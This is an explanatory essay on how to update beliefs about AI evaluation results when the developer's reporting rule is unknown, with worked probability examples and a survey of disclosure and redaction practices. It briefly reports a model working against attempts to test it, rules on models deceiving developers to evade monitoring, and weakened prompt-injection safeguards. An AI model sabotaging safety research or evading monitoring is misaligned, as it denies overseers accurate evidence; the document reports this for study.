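# How to update on AI evaluation results when the rule for reporting them is unknown

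## Why does it matter how a result came to be reported?

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI models and publish part of what they find. Most people who rely on those findings never see the testing. They have to judge how capable or dangerous a model is from a score in a table, a few paragraphs in the document released with the model, or an entry in a database of accidents. Probability theory offers a standard way to revise such a judgement when a new fact comes in. But when that fact is a published result, somebody decided to publish it and might not have done so had the result been different. How far it should change a reader's mind therefore depends on that decision as well as on the result.

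### What people report

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed questions and a fixed way of scoring them, so that people can compare models with one another and over time. A model's benchmark score is often the share of questions it answers correctly. A score can measure something narrower than its label suggests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) traced the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500.

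A first-party result comes from the model's developer, and a third-party result comes from anyone else. The distinction applies to single results more than to publishers, because one document can contain both kinds. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 248 sources that appeared after models were released and found 20 in which a developer gave figures for both its own model and other companies' models. They also write that users and policymakers commonly rely on reported results when deciding whether to adopt a system, partly because doing so takes no computing power of their own.

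The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident report roughly as a record of a case in which an AI system failed, or someone misused it, in a potentially harmful way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use, which differ on which events count. Those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU's AI Act require that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". California's law SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The same near miss may therefore be reported under one definition but not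 another.

### Passing a test and being told about it

A reader starts with a prior, the probability that he or she gives to a hypothesis before hearing the report. The probability afterwards is the posterior. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the report if it is false. Written in odds, the connection is a multiplication:

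posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the reader exactly where he or she was. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

Both probabilities in the ratio concern the report that the model passed a test, which is a different event from the pass itself, since a model can pass without anyone outside hearing of it. If, among models that pass, the chance of our hearing about it differs between safe and dangerous ones, then the report is evidence beyond the pass itself. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2002) distinguishes a "naive" list of possibilities, which contains only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated" list, which pairs each of them with what the speaker would say in that case. Updating on the sophisticated list gives the right answer, but updating on the naive list often does not.

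The reporting rule is the speaker's half of the sophisticated list: what a reporter would have published for each possible set of results, including those that did not occur. Ordinary conditioning is a shortcut that leaves this rule out and treats the reported fact as if one had simply learned that it is true.

The reporting rule can matter a lot even when everything in the report is true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

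Suppose the speaker chose those three flips beforehand and would have announced them however they landed. Each head doubles the odds, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or 0.89. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the ratio is 8/128 = 1/16 and the probability is 1/17, or 0.06. Or suppose the speaker mentions three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. The coin that favours heads gives at least three 99.7% of the time and the other coin 70% of the time, so the probability is 0.59.

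An outsider reading an AI evaluation may not know which tests the developer ran, what those tests showed, or what the developer would have published had the results been different. Somebody with access to the company's files could recover the first two, but the third is harder to recover because it concerns results that never happened. The best evidence for it is a commitment made before the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work with the model begins.

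Published documents seldom supply the missing information. Reuel and colleagues gave commitments of this sort no field in their Evaluation Cards, a standard record for published results, reasoning that a record built from published documents should only cover things likely to appear in them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 0 to 2 for how fully they gave various kinds of context. The lowest average, 0.15, was for the integrity of the process, which includes how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. The scores measure disclosure, so a low one doesn't prove bad conduct. But developers have an interest in favourable results, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report on it is selective.

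### One sentence under three reporting rules

Suppose a model is either safe or hazardous, and a reader gives each a probability of 1/2. A safe model passes any given test with probability 0.9, and a hazardous model with probability 0.5. For either kind of model, the outcomes of different tests are independent. The developer never lies, and tells the reader only that the model passed a test.

Under rule A, the developer names one test in advance and reports its outcome whatever happens. A safe model leads to the sentence with probability 0.9 and a hazardous one with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Since the prior odds are even, the posterior probability that the model is safe is

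0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64

Under rule B, the developer runs five tests and reports a pass if there is one. The sentence fails to appear only when the model fails all five. For a safe model the probability of the sentence is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999, and for a hazardous model it is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.96875. The posterior is

0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.96875) = 0.51

Under rule C, the developer runs five tests and mentions a pass only if the model passes all five. A safe model manages that with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59049 and a hazardous model with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, so the posterior is

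0.59049 / (0.59049 + 0.03125) = 0.95

| Rule | Chance of the sentence if safe | Chance of the sentence if hazardous | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one test, named in advance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| B: five tests, any pass | 0.99999 | 0.969 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| C: five tests, all passes | 0.590 | 0.031 | 18.9 | 0.95 |

Rule C resembles the policy of a cautious legal department that allows no safety claim, however modest, unless every test supports it. It may still look contrived, since a developer with five passes would usually advertise all five. Rule B is more like a marketing department's policy. It produces the sentence for 97% of hazardous models, so under that rule the sentence is weak evidence that a model is safe.

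Ordinary conditioning on one pass gives 0.64 in all three cases. That is correct under rule A, too high under rule B and much too low under rule C. (Statisticians call the condition under which this shortcut is correct "coarsening at random".) A more careful reader who knows there were five tests might condition on the literal meaning of the sentence, that there was at least one pass in five. This gives 0.51, which is correct under rule B but even further off under rule C.

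The likelihood ratios do not depend on the reader's prior. A reader with a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would end at 0.94 under rule A, 0.90 under rule B and 0.99 under rule C. Two readers with different priors can therefore disagree about the model and still agree on how strong the report is as evidence, provided they agree on the rule.

### What each missing piece is worth

The number of tests a developer ran, which people usually ask about first, is not enough to determine the posterior. Developers following rules B and C both run five tests, but the posterior is 0.51 under rule B and 0.95 under rule C.

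A reader learns far more from seeing all five results. The probability that the model is safe is 0.003 after one pass in five, 0.03 after two, 0.19 after three, 0.68 after four and 0.95 after five. Rule B produces the same positive report in all these cases, and the probability of 0.51 under that rule is an average over them. A reader who has all the results doesn't need to know the reporting rule, as long as there was no sixth test. This is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded.

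When the results stay private, the rule can matter even if nothing else differs. Suppose two developers run the same five tests on the same model, and it passes all of them. One developer follows rule B and the other rule C, and both announce that the model passed a test. A reader who knows the rules should put the probability of safety at 0.51 after the first announcement and at 0.95 after the second. The developers differ only in what they would have done if the model had failed a test. The one following rule B would still have made the announcement, as long as the model had passed another test, while the one following rule C would have said nothing.

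If the developer names the test, the posterior can change, depending on how the developer chose which test to name. Suppose a developer following rule B says the model passed test 3. If the developer picked at random among the passes, the posterior is still 0.51, because test 3 is as likely to be picked as any other test, whether the model is safe or hazardous. If the developer went down a numbered list and named the first pass, the model must have failed tests 1 and 2. A safe model fails the first two tests and passes the third with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and a hazardous one does so with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The posterior is then 0.009/0.134, or 0.07, so a true report that the model passed a safety test is strong evidence that the model is hazardous.

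The size of these gaps depends on the assumption that the tests are independent. Real tests of one model probably overlap, so a model that passes one is more likely to pass the next for reasons unrelated to safety. In the extreme case, all five tests are effectively the same test, the model passes all or none, and rules A, B and C all give 0.64. Adding independent tests widens the gaps. With ten tests instead of five, the posterior under rule B falls to 0.5002, and the sentence provides almost no evidence.

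Readers should not disregard a report just because it might have gone through a filter. Yudkowsky warns against this practice, which lets people dismiss whatever evidence they dislike. In the example, a reader who ignored the sentence would stay at 0.50, which is nearly right under rule B but ignores a likelihood ratio of almost 19 under rule C.

The calculations so far assumed that the rule is known, but an outsider rarely knows it. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the probabilities on the sophisticated list are often unclear, and that sometimes even its entries are. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also starts from the problem that people often lack the information to identify the mechanism behind what they hear. A reader could decline to choose a rule and give the whole range, from 0.51 to 0.95, but a range that wide may be of little use to somebody who has to approve or reject a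 model. A reader could also try to find out which rules are common. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that we really want to know which filters are typical in particular areas of life, and so what testimony there is worth. But it remains unclear what a reader should believe after a single developer announces that its model passed a test, if the reader does not know whether the developer followed rule A, B or C.

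## How are AI evaluation results filtered before outsiders see them?

AI developers choose which tests to run, which version of the model to test, which prompts and tools to give it, and which models to compare it with. Later they decide whether and when to publish the results, and what to cut. Researchers and journalists have found evidence of filtering at each of these points, but the evidence varies in strength. Sometimes an outside reviewer has seen the withheld material, or the company has acknowledged withholding it. More often, outsiders can establish only that something is missing, possibly because nobody ran the test.

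### Which tests, and on which model

The AI Agent Index is a yearly survey of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. For the latest edition, a team led by Cambridge researcher Leon Staufer collected what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (February 2026), developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from third-party testing for 23. Developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with what the team calls frontier levels of autonomy.

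These counts show where developers published no results. The missing results may have been good or bad, or the tests may never have been run. Staufer suspects something more deliberate, because developers share much more about what their agents can do than about safety, and calls the imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing". The imbalance is consistent with that reading, but it would also arise if companies tested capabilities more than safety.

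Staufer adds that many developers publish safety information about an agent's underlying language model but little about the agent itself. The agent's planning, tools and memory can change how it behaves, so a true result about the model may not hold for the agent. Readers can notice this substitution if the developer says exactly which system it tested. It is much harder to notice when a developer chooses among several versions of one model, as with the private variants that companies tested on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

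Developers also choose different tests for the same danger, or describe the same test differently. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests for chemical and biological misuse of o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each benchmark against STREAM, a checklist of what such a report should contain. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

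Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, and no company met the other seven. Companies met fewer criteria for any single benchmark. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another, and Google never met more than 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already documented these tests better than the rest, so the industry as a whole probably disclosed less.

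One of the seven unmet criteria comes close to requiring companies to disclose their reporting rule. The criterion is that a company states concretely which results would have changed its conclusion about its model's capabilities, and none did. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI sets thresholds internally, but a reader couldn't tell how a different set of scores would have changed the overall conclusion.

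### Prompts, tools and settings

A model's score depends on its instructions, the tools it may use and the answer format. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder format, in which they had to pick out every correct answer to each question. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

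A test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring when it shows no improvement, and here the easier format hid an improvement of nine percentage points. But nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the format for that reason. The company named the format in the report, and SecureBio published its own recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI didn't explain how the choice might affect the result.

The largest count of missing settings comes from Evaluation Cards, a standard record that Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026. They filled it with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from public leaderboards, common testing software and other researchers' contributions. Their software first matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then checked whether each result included the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

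Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 93.9%. For benchmarks that test agents, the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent were always missing. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

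When a report omits a setting such as temperature, the omission doesn't by itself show that the developer selected which results to report. The developer may have tried one temperature or fifty. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators sometimes leave a field empty by choice and sometimes because nobody recorded the information. But their audit shows that readers who want to check for selection can almost never do so.

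Even a complete list of settings may not be enough to repeat a test. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula analysed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the document that describes the new models' tests and safeguards. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or on very large amounts of computing power, and others on configurations that the company doesn't offer to the public. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

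### What the score stands next to

A score of 59% means little to most people without another score to compare it with. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined where these comparison scores came from in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 reports, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other publications. In eight, they reran the competing models under one setup, and eight included a third-party evaluation.

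Sometimes a developer has to copy a competitor's published score because it has no access to the model. But the copied score was produced with someone else's prompts and settings, so a gap between the two models' scores may come from differences in how they were tested. If the competitor's model has several published scores, the developer can also pick the lowest. Türkoğlu's counts don't show whether anyone did this. A reader could check only if the developer says which scores it copied and from where.

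Developers also left out comparisons that would have tested their explanations. The reports contain 73 claims that some part of a model's design or training was new. For 19 of these claims, developers reported comparing the model with and without the new part while keeping its size and training data the same. They reported no comparison at all for 34. They may have run comparisons for these 34 and not reported them, or never run any. Türkoğlu points out that a controlled test uses computing power that could have gone into the released model, so many of the gaps could have an innocent explanation.

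These figures are tentative because two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and no human has checked the coding. The first two did agree well on copied scores and third-party evaluations. The sample also leaves out the least documented models, those without a linked paper.

The choice of comparison can change the impression that evaluation results give. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, a reader worried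 about misuse would learn more from the experts' scores than from those of an older Gemini. A reader who knew that the experts' scores existed could notice that Google had left them out.

A company can also publish an unwelcome comparison but give it little prominence. Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic included this finding in the system card. It also reported that the new model's safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Simula's analysts say these setbacks appear inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline, and they call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

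That criticism is partly a judgement about tone. Simula's analysts found the setbacks in Anthropic's own document, so the company did disclose them. The analysts also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Still, a reader who relies on the headline is less well informed than one who reads the whole card.

The analysts found one omission only by comparing the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. It still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

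### Whether a second party reports, and when

When two organisations test the same model separately, a reader has some protection against selection by either of them, but this is rare. In the Evaluation Cards collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party. First-party results are most often the only ones for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and seldom for safety benchmarks (0.8%). However, the collection is built from public sources, so it is likely to miss the many safety evaluations that use private questions.

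When several organisations reported on the same model, benchmark and metric, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such groups (51.9%), scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. This does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable, because the 181 groups are a very small part of the collection and people may be more inclined to retest a model whose score surprises them. Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold.

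A disagreement between organisations' scores also does not show who selected results, or whether anyone did. Different prompts can cause a disagreement, and so can chance, which the threshold does not account for. One of Anthropic's private benchmarks has 33 questions, so two more correct answers would raise a score by six percentage points. The disagreements do show that one organisation's score may be a poor guide to what another would find.

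Reed and colleagues note that when they made their selection in 2025, some companies had not released reports for their flagship models and others gave too little detail for a comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published system cards that Simula could compare in 2026. Anthropic also issues separate Risk Reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. Documentation is much less complete for agents. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had their own system cards.

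Criticism of a document can also arrive well after the document itself. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered, among other dangers, AI speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, responded on 5 November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report waited more than two months for that second opinion. There is no sign that anyone delayed it on purpose, and METR needed time to study a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. But outsiders who see only the dates of the two documents would find it hard to tell whether someone had held up the review.

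### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator with access to a company's files may not be free to publish what it finds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

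These people said the companies worried most that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

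Both companies disputed part of this picture, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

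The claim that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October therefore comes from anonymous sources. The narrower controls are better supported, because the companies described them themselves. One of the sources also told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and conclusions based on it.

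METR published its first assessment of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The agreement allowed METR to tell readers about the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see that evidence was removed and roughly where, but they cannot weigh it for themselves, and METR writes that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

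*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), describes how Anthropic's August report gave a less precise estimate in its public version than in its private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was closer to 1.2 or to 1.97.

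### When withholding is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A detailed account of how a model performed on a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a benchmark loses its value if its questions end up in training data. An independent reader of the full report can check whether such reasons account for the redactions. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

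How a redaction affects the evidence depends on when the developer would have made it. If a company removes its training methods from every review, whatever the review finds, readers learn nothing about the model from the removal, although they have less to go on. But if the company removes only the methods that have made its research much faster, heavy redaction is a sign of rapid progress. A policy of removing whatever might help competitors could easily lead to this second kind of redaction, even if the company doesn't want to mislead anybody, because methods that don't work are of little use to a competitor.

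A company's right to veto an outside review can affect how much readers learn from published reviews, even if the company never uses it. On 20 October METR released a review, which it had agreed to write before the new arrangement, of another part of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is good evidence about this review but weaker evidence about reviews in general, because readers would probably never hear of one that a company had vetoed.

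In May, METR (2026) published its opinion that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey of employees was weak evidence. The full review adds that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that the reviewers did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic therefore does not suppress all criticism, but outsiders cannot tell whether it or any other company has suppressed some.

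METR has been unusually open about how it filtered its own results. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could leave without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

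METR stands by its conclusions, and four of the largest developers stayed to the end. There is no evidence that a fifth company joined and withdrew, but if one had, the published report could have looked exactly the same.

### Secrecy about government reviews

Governments also test models, and in the United States even the procedure is secret. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework's text, the terms for participating companies, the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal basis for the scheme. Allen (2026) describes the lawsuit on the group's website in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

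On 30 October 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding everything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports a total of 30 records and 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged discussions within government. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

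The government's answer means that if officials announce that a model has passed the government's review, the public won't be able to look up what a pass required or whether officials would have announced a failure. The answer doesn't establish that officials are holding back an unfavourable finding about a particular model, because Protect Democracy had asked for the scheme's rules, not for test results.

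## When is ordinary conditioning correct?

Ordinary conditioning is correct exactly when the data are coarsened at random (CAR), a condition that the statisticians Heitjan and Rubin identified in 1991 while working on incomplete data. Data are "coarse" when they only narrow the truth down to a set of possibilities. Most published evaluation results are coarse, since a report that a model passed a test is compatible with many different facts about the model and its other tests.

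### The condition and its proof

Grünwald and Halpern write W for the naive space, which is the list of possible states. Each message corresponds to a subset U of W, the states in which the message is true. The sophisticated space consists of pairs (w, U), where w is the true state and U is the message the speaker sends. The speaker never lies, so w always belongs to U. A reporting rule is a list of probabilities P(says U | w), one for each pair of state and message.

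CAR holds for a message U if P(says U | w) is the same number for every state w in U that has a positive prior probability. To see why this is the right condition, start from Bayes' rule in the sophisticated space:

P(w | says U) = P(w) × P(says U | w) / Σ P(v) × P(says U | v)

The sum runs over all states v in U. If P(says U | v) is the same number c for every v, c cancels and leaves P(w)/P(U), which is the result of ordinary conditioning. Conversely, if ordinary conditioning is correct, then P(w | says U) = P(w)/P(U), and Bayes' rule gives P(says U | w) = P(says U)/P(U). The right-hand side does not depend on w, so the probability of the message is the same in every state in U, and CAR holds.

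Ordinary conditioning can be correct even when c, the chance of publication, is small. If a developer publishes a result with probability 1/100 in every state compatible with it, readers who condition on that result are not misled. Errors arise when the probability varies between those states.

### Three safeguards, one of them broken

Suppose exactly one of a model's three safeguards has failed, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. An auditor asks about safeguard 1. The developer won't discuss it but agrees to name one of the other two that is sound, and truthfully names safeguard 2. How probable is it now that safeguard 1 has failed?

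Ordinary conditioning crosses out safeguard 2 and divides the probability equally between the other two, so the answer is 1/2. To find the correct answer, consider what the developer would say in each state. If safeguard 3 has failed, the developer has to name safeguard 2. If safeguard 2 has failed, the developer can't name it. If safeguard 1 has failed, both of the others are sound and the developer has a choice. Let a be the probability that it then names safeguard 2. The probability that safeguard 1 has failed is

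(1/3 × a) / (1/3 × a + 1/3 × 1) = a/(1 + a)

This probability lies between 0 and 1/2, depending on a. By the same reasoning, the probability after "safeguard 3 is sound" is (1 − a)/(2 − a).

| a | Safeguard 1 has failed, after "2 is sound" | Safeguard 1 has failed, after "3 is sound" | Ordinary conditioning, after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
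| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

CAR cannot hold for both messages. If safeguard 1 has failed, the developer says "safeguard 2 is sound" with probability a and "safeguard 3 is sound" with probability 1 − a. The first message has probability 1 if safeguard 3 has failed, and CAR requires the two probabilities to be equal, so a must be 1. The second message has probability 1 if safeguard 2 has failed, so a must be 0. If the developer names safeguard 2 whenever it is sound, ordinary conditioning is correct for the first message, but the second proves that safeguard 1 is working, because the developer sends it only when safeguard 2 has failed.

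Ordinary conditioning raises the probability that safeguard 1 has failed from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever safeguard the developer names. This is a simpler sign that something is wrong with the answer of 1/2, because the auditor could predict the increase before asking the question and would have no reason to wait for the answer. The correct probabilities, weighted by how often the developer sends each message, average to 1/3 for every value of a.

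The example has the same structure as the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors and the host, who knows where it is, opens a door that the contestant did not pick and reveals a goat. It also matches the older puzzle of the three prisoners. In the version in Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), one of Art, Bob and Carl faces execution. Art doesn't know which, and he persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free. If Art conditions in the ordinary way, his probability of survival falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. If he assumes that the guard would choose at random between two possible names, it stays at 2/3. But Shafer points out that Art may have no evidence about how the guard would choose. The auditor may likewise have no evidence about a, although minimax updating, which minimises the worst expected loss,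 gives 1/3.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a speaker uses two messages that can both be true, CAR fails for at least one of them, unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating*, someone sees a die roll and reveals either that it was between 1 and 4 or that it was between 3 and 6, choosing at random if both are true. After hearing "between 1 and 4", a listener who conditions in the ordinary way gives a roll of 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because half the time a 3 would have led to the other message. Risk ratings have the same structure if a developer can describe a moderate risk as either "moderate or lower" or "moderate or higher".

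### Messages that do not overlap

Ordinary conditioning is safe under any prior if no two possible messages can be true together. The messages then partition the possibilities, so the speaker has only one true message to send in each state. Grünwald and Halpern show that this is the only arrangement of messages that guarantees CAR. A reader can therefore recognise a risk without knowing anything about a, just by noticing that the possible messages overlap, as *Safe Probability* (2016) explains for the Monty Hall case.

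A fixed reporting template produces a partition. If a developer always publishes the results of the same three pass/fail tests, good or bad, each of the eight possible reports excludes the other seven. Rule A from the opening example is a template with one entry, the test named in advance.

Ordinary conditioning can be correct even when a developer suppresses every failure. Suppose everyone knows that the developer runs one particular test on every model and announces only passes. A pass always leads to an announcement and a failure to silence, so a reader who hears of a pass can condition on it in the ordinary way. Selective publication makes ordinary conditioning unreliable when there are several results to choose from, or when the decision to publish depends on something else that bears on the model's safety.

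Omission is also harmless if what is omitted doesn't depend on the results. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure in which the speaker chooses one of several partitions at random, without looking at the true state, and then truthfully reports which part of that partition contains the state. They compare this to choosing a sensor at random and reading it. In the safeguards example, the developer could pick one of the three safeguards at random and report whether it is sound or broken. The probability of hearing "safeguard 2 is sound" would then be 1/3 whether safeguard 1 or safeguard 3 has failed, so CAR holds and the ordinary answer of 1/2 is correct, even though the auditor hears the same true sentence as before.

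It can be hard to judge whether an omission is unrelated to the results. Grünwald and Halpern discuss drug trials, where patients who drop out leave no final measurement. Analysts can ignore the dropouts if the drug affected them as it did everyone else, but in one trial physicians thought it had affected them very differently. Similarly, if a tenth of the runs in an evaluation are missing, readers can probably ignore the gap if a server crashed, but not if the runs timed out because the model got stuck on the hardest tasks.

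### How rare the condition is

Messages that overlap can still satisfy CAR, but only if their probabilities happen to match across the cases they leave open. Suppose the auditor doesn't single out safeguard 1, and the developer tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two working safeguards to name as sound. The message "Safeguard 2 is sound" then has probability 1/2 whether safeguard 1 or safeguard 3 has failed. CAR holds for all three possible messages, so 1/2 is again the correct answer.

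This depends on the coin being exactly fair. Under CAR each message has a single probability in all the states where it is true, so let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of naming each safeguard when it is sound. The developer always names one, which gives an equation for each state:

- if safeguard 1 has failed, p₂ + p₃ = 1
- if safeguard 2 has failed, p₁ + p₃ = 1
- if safeguard 3 has failed, p₁ + p₂ = 1

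The only solution is 1/2 for all three. A developer that instead names the first sound safeguard on a numbered list will name safeguard 2 only when safeguard 1 has failed.

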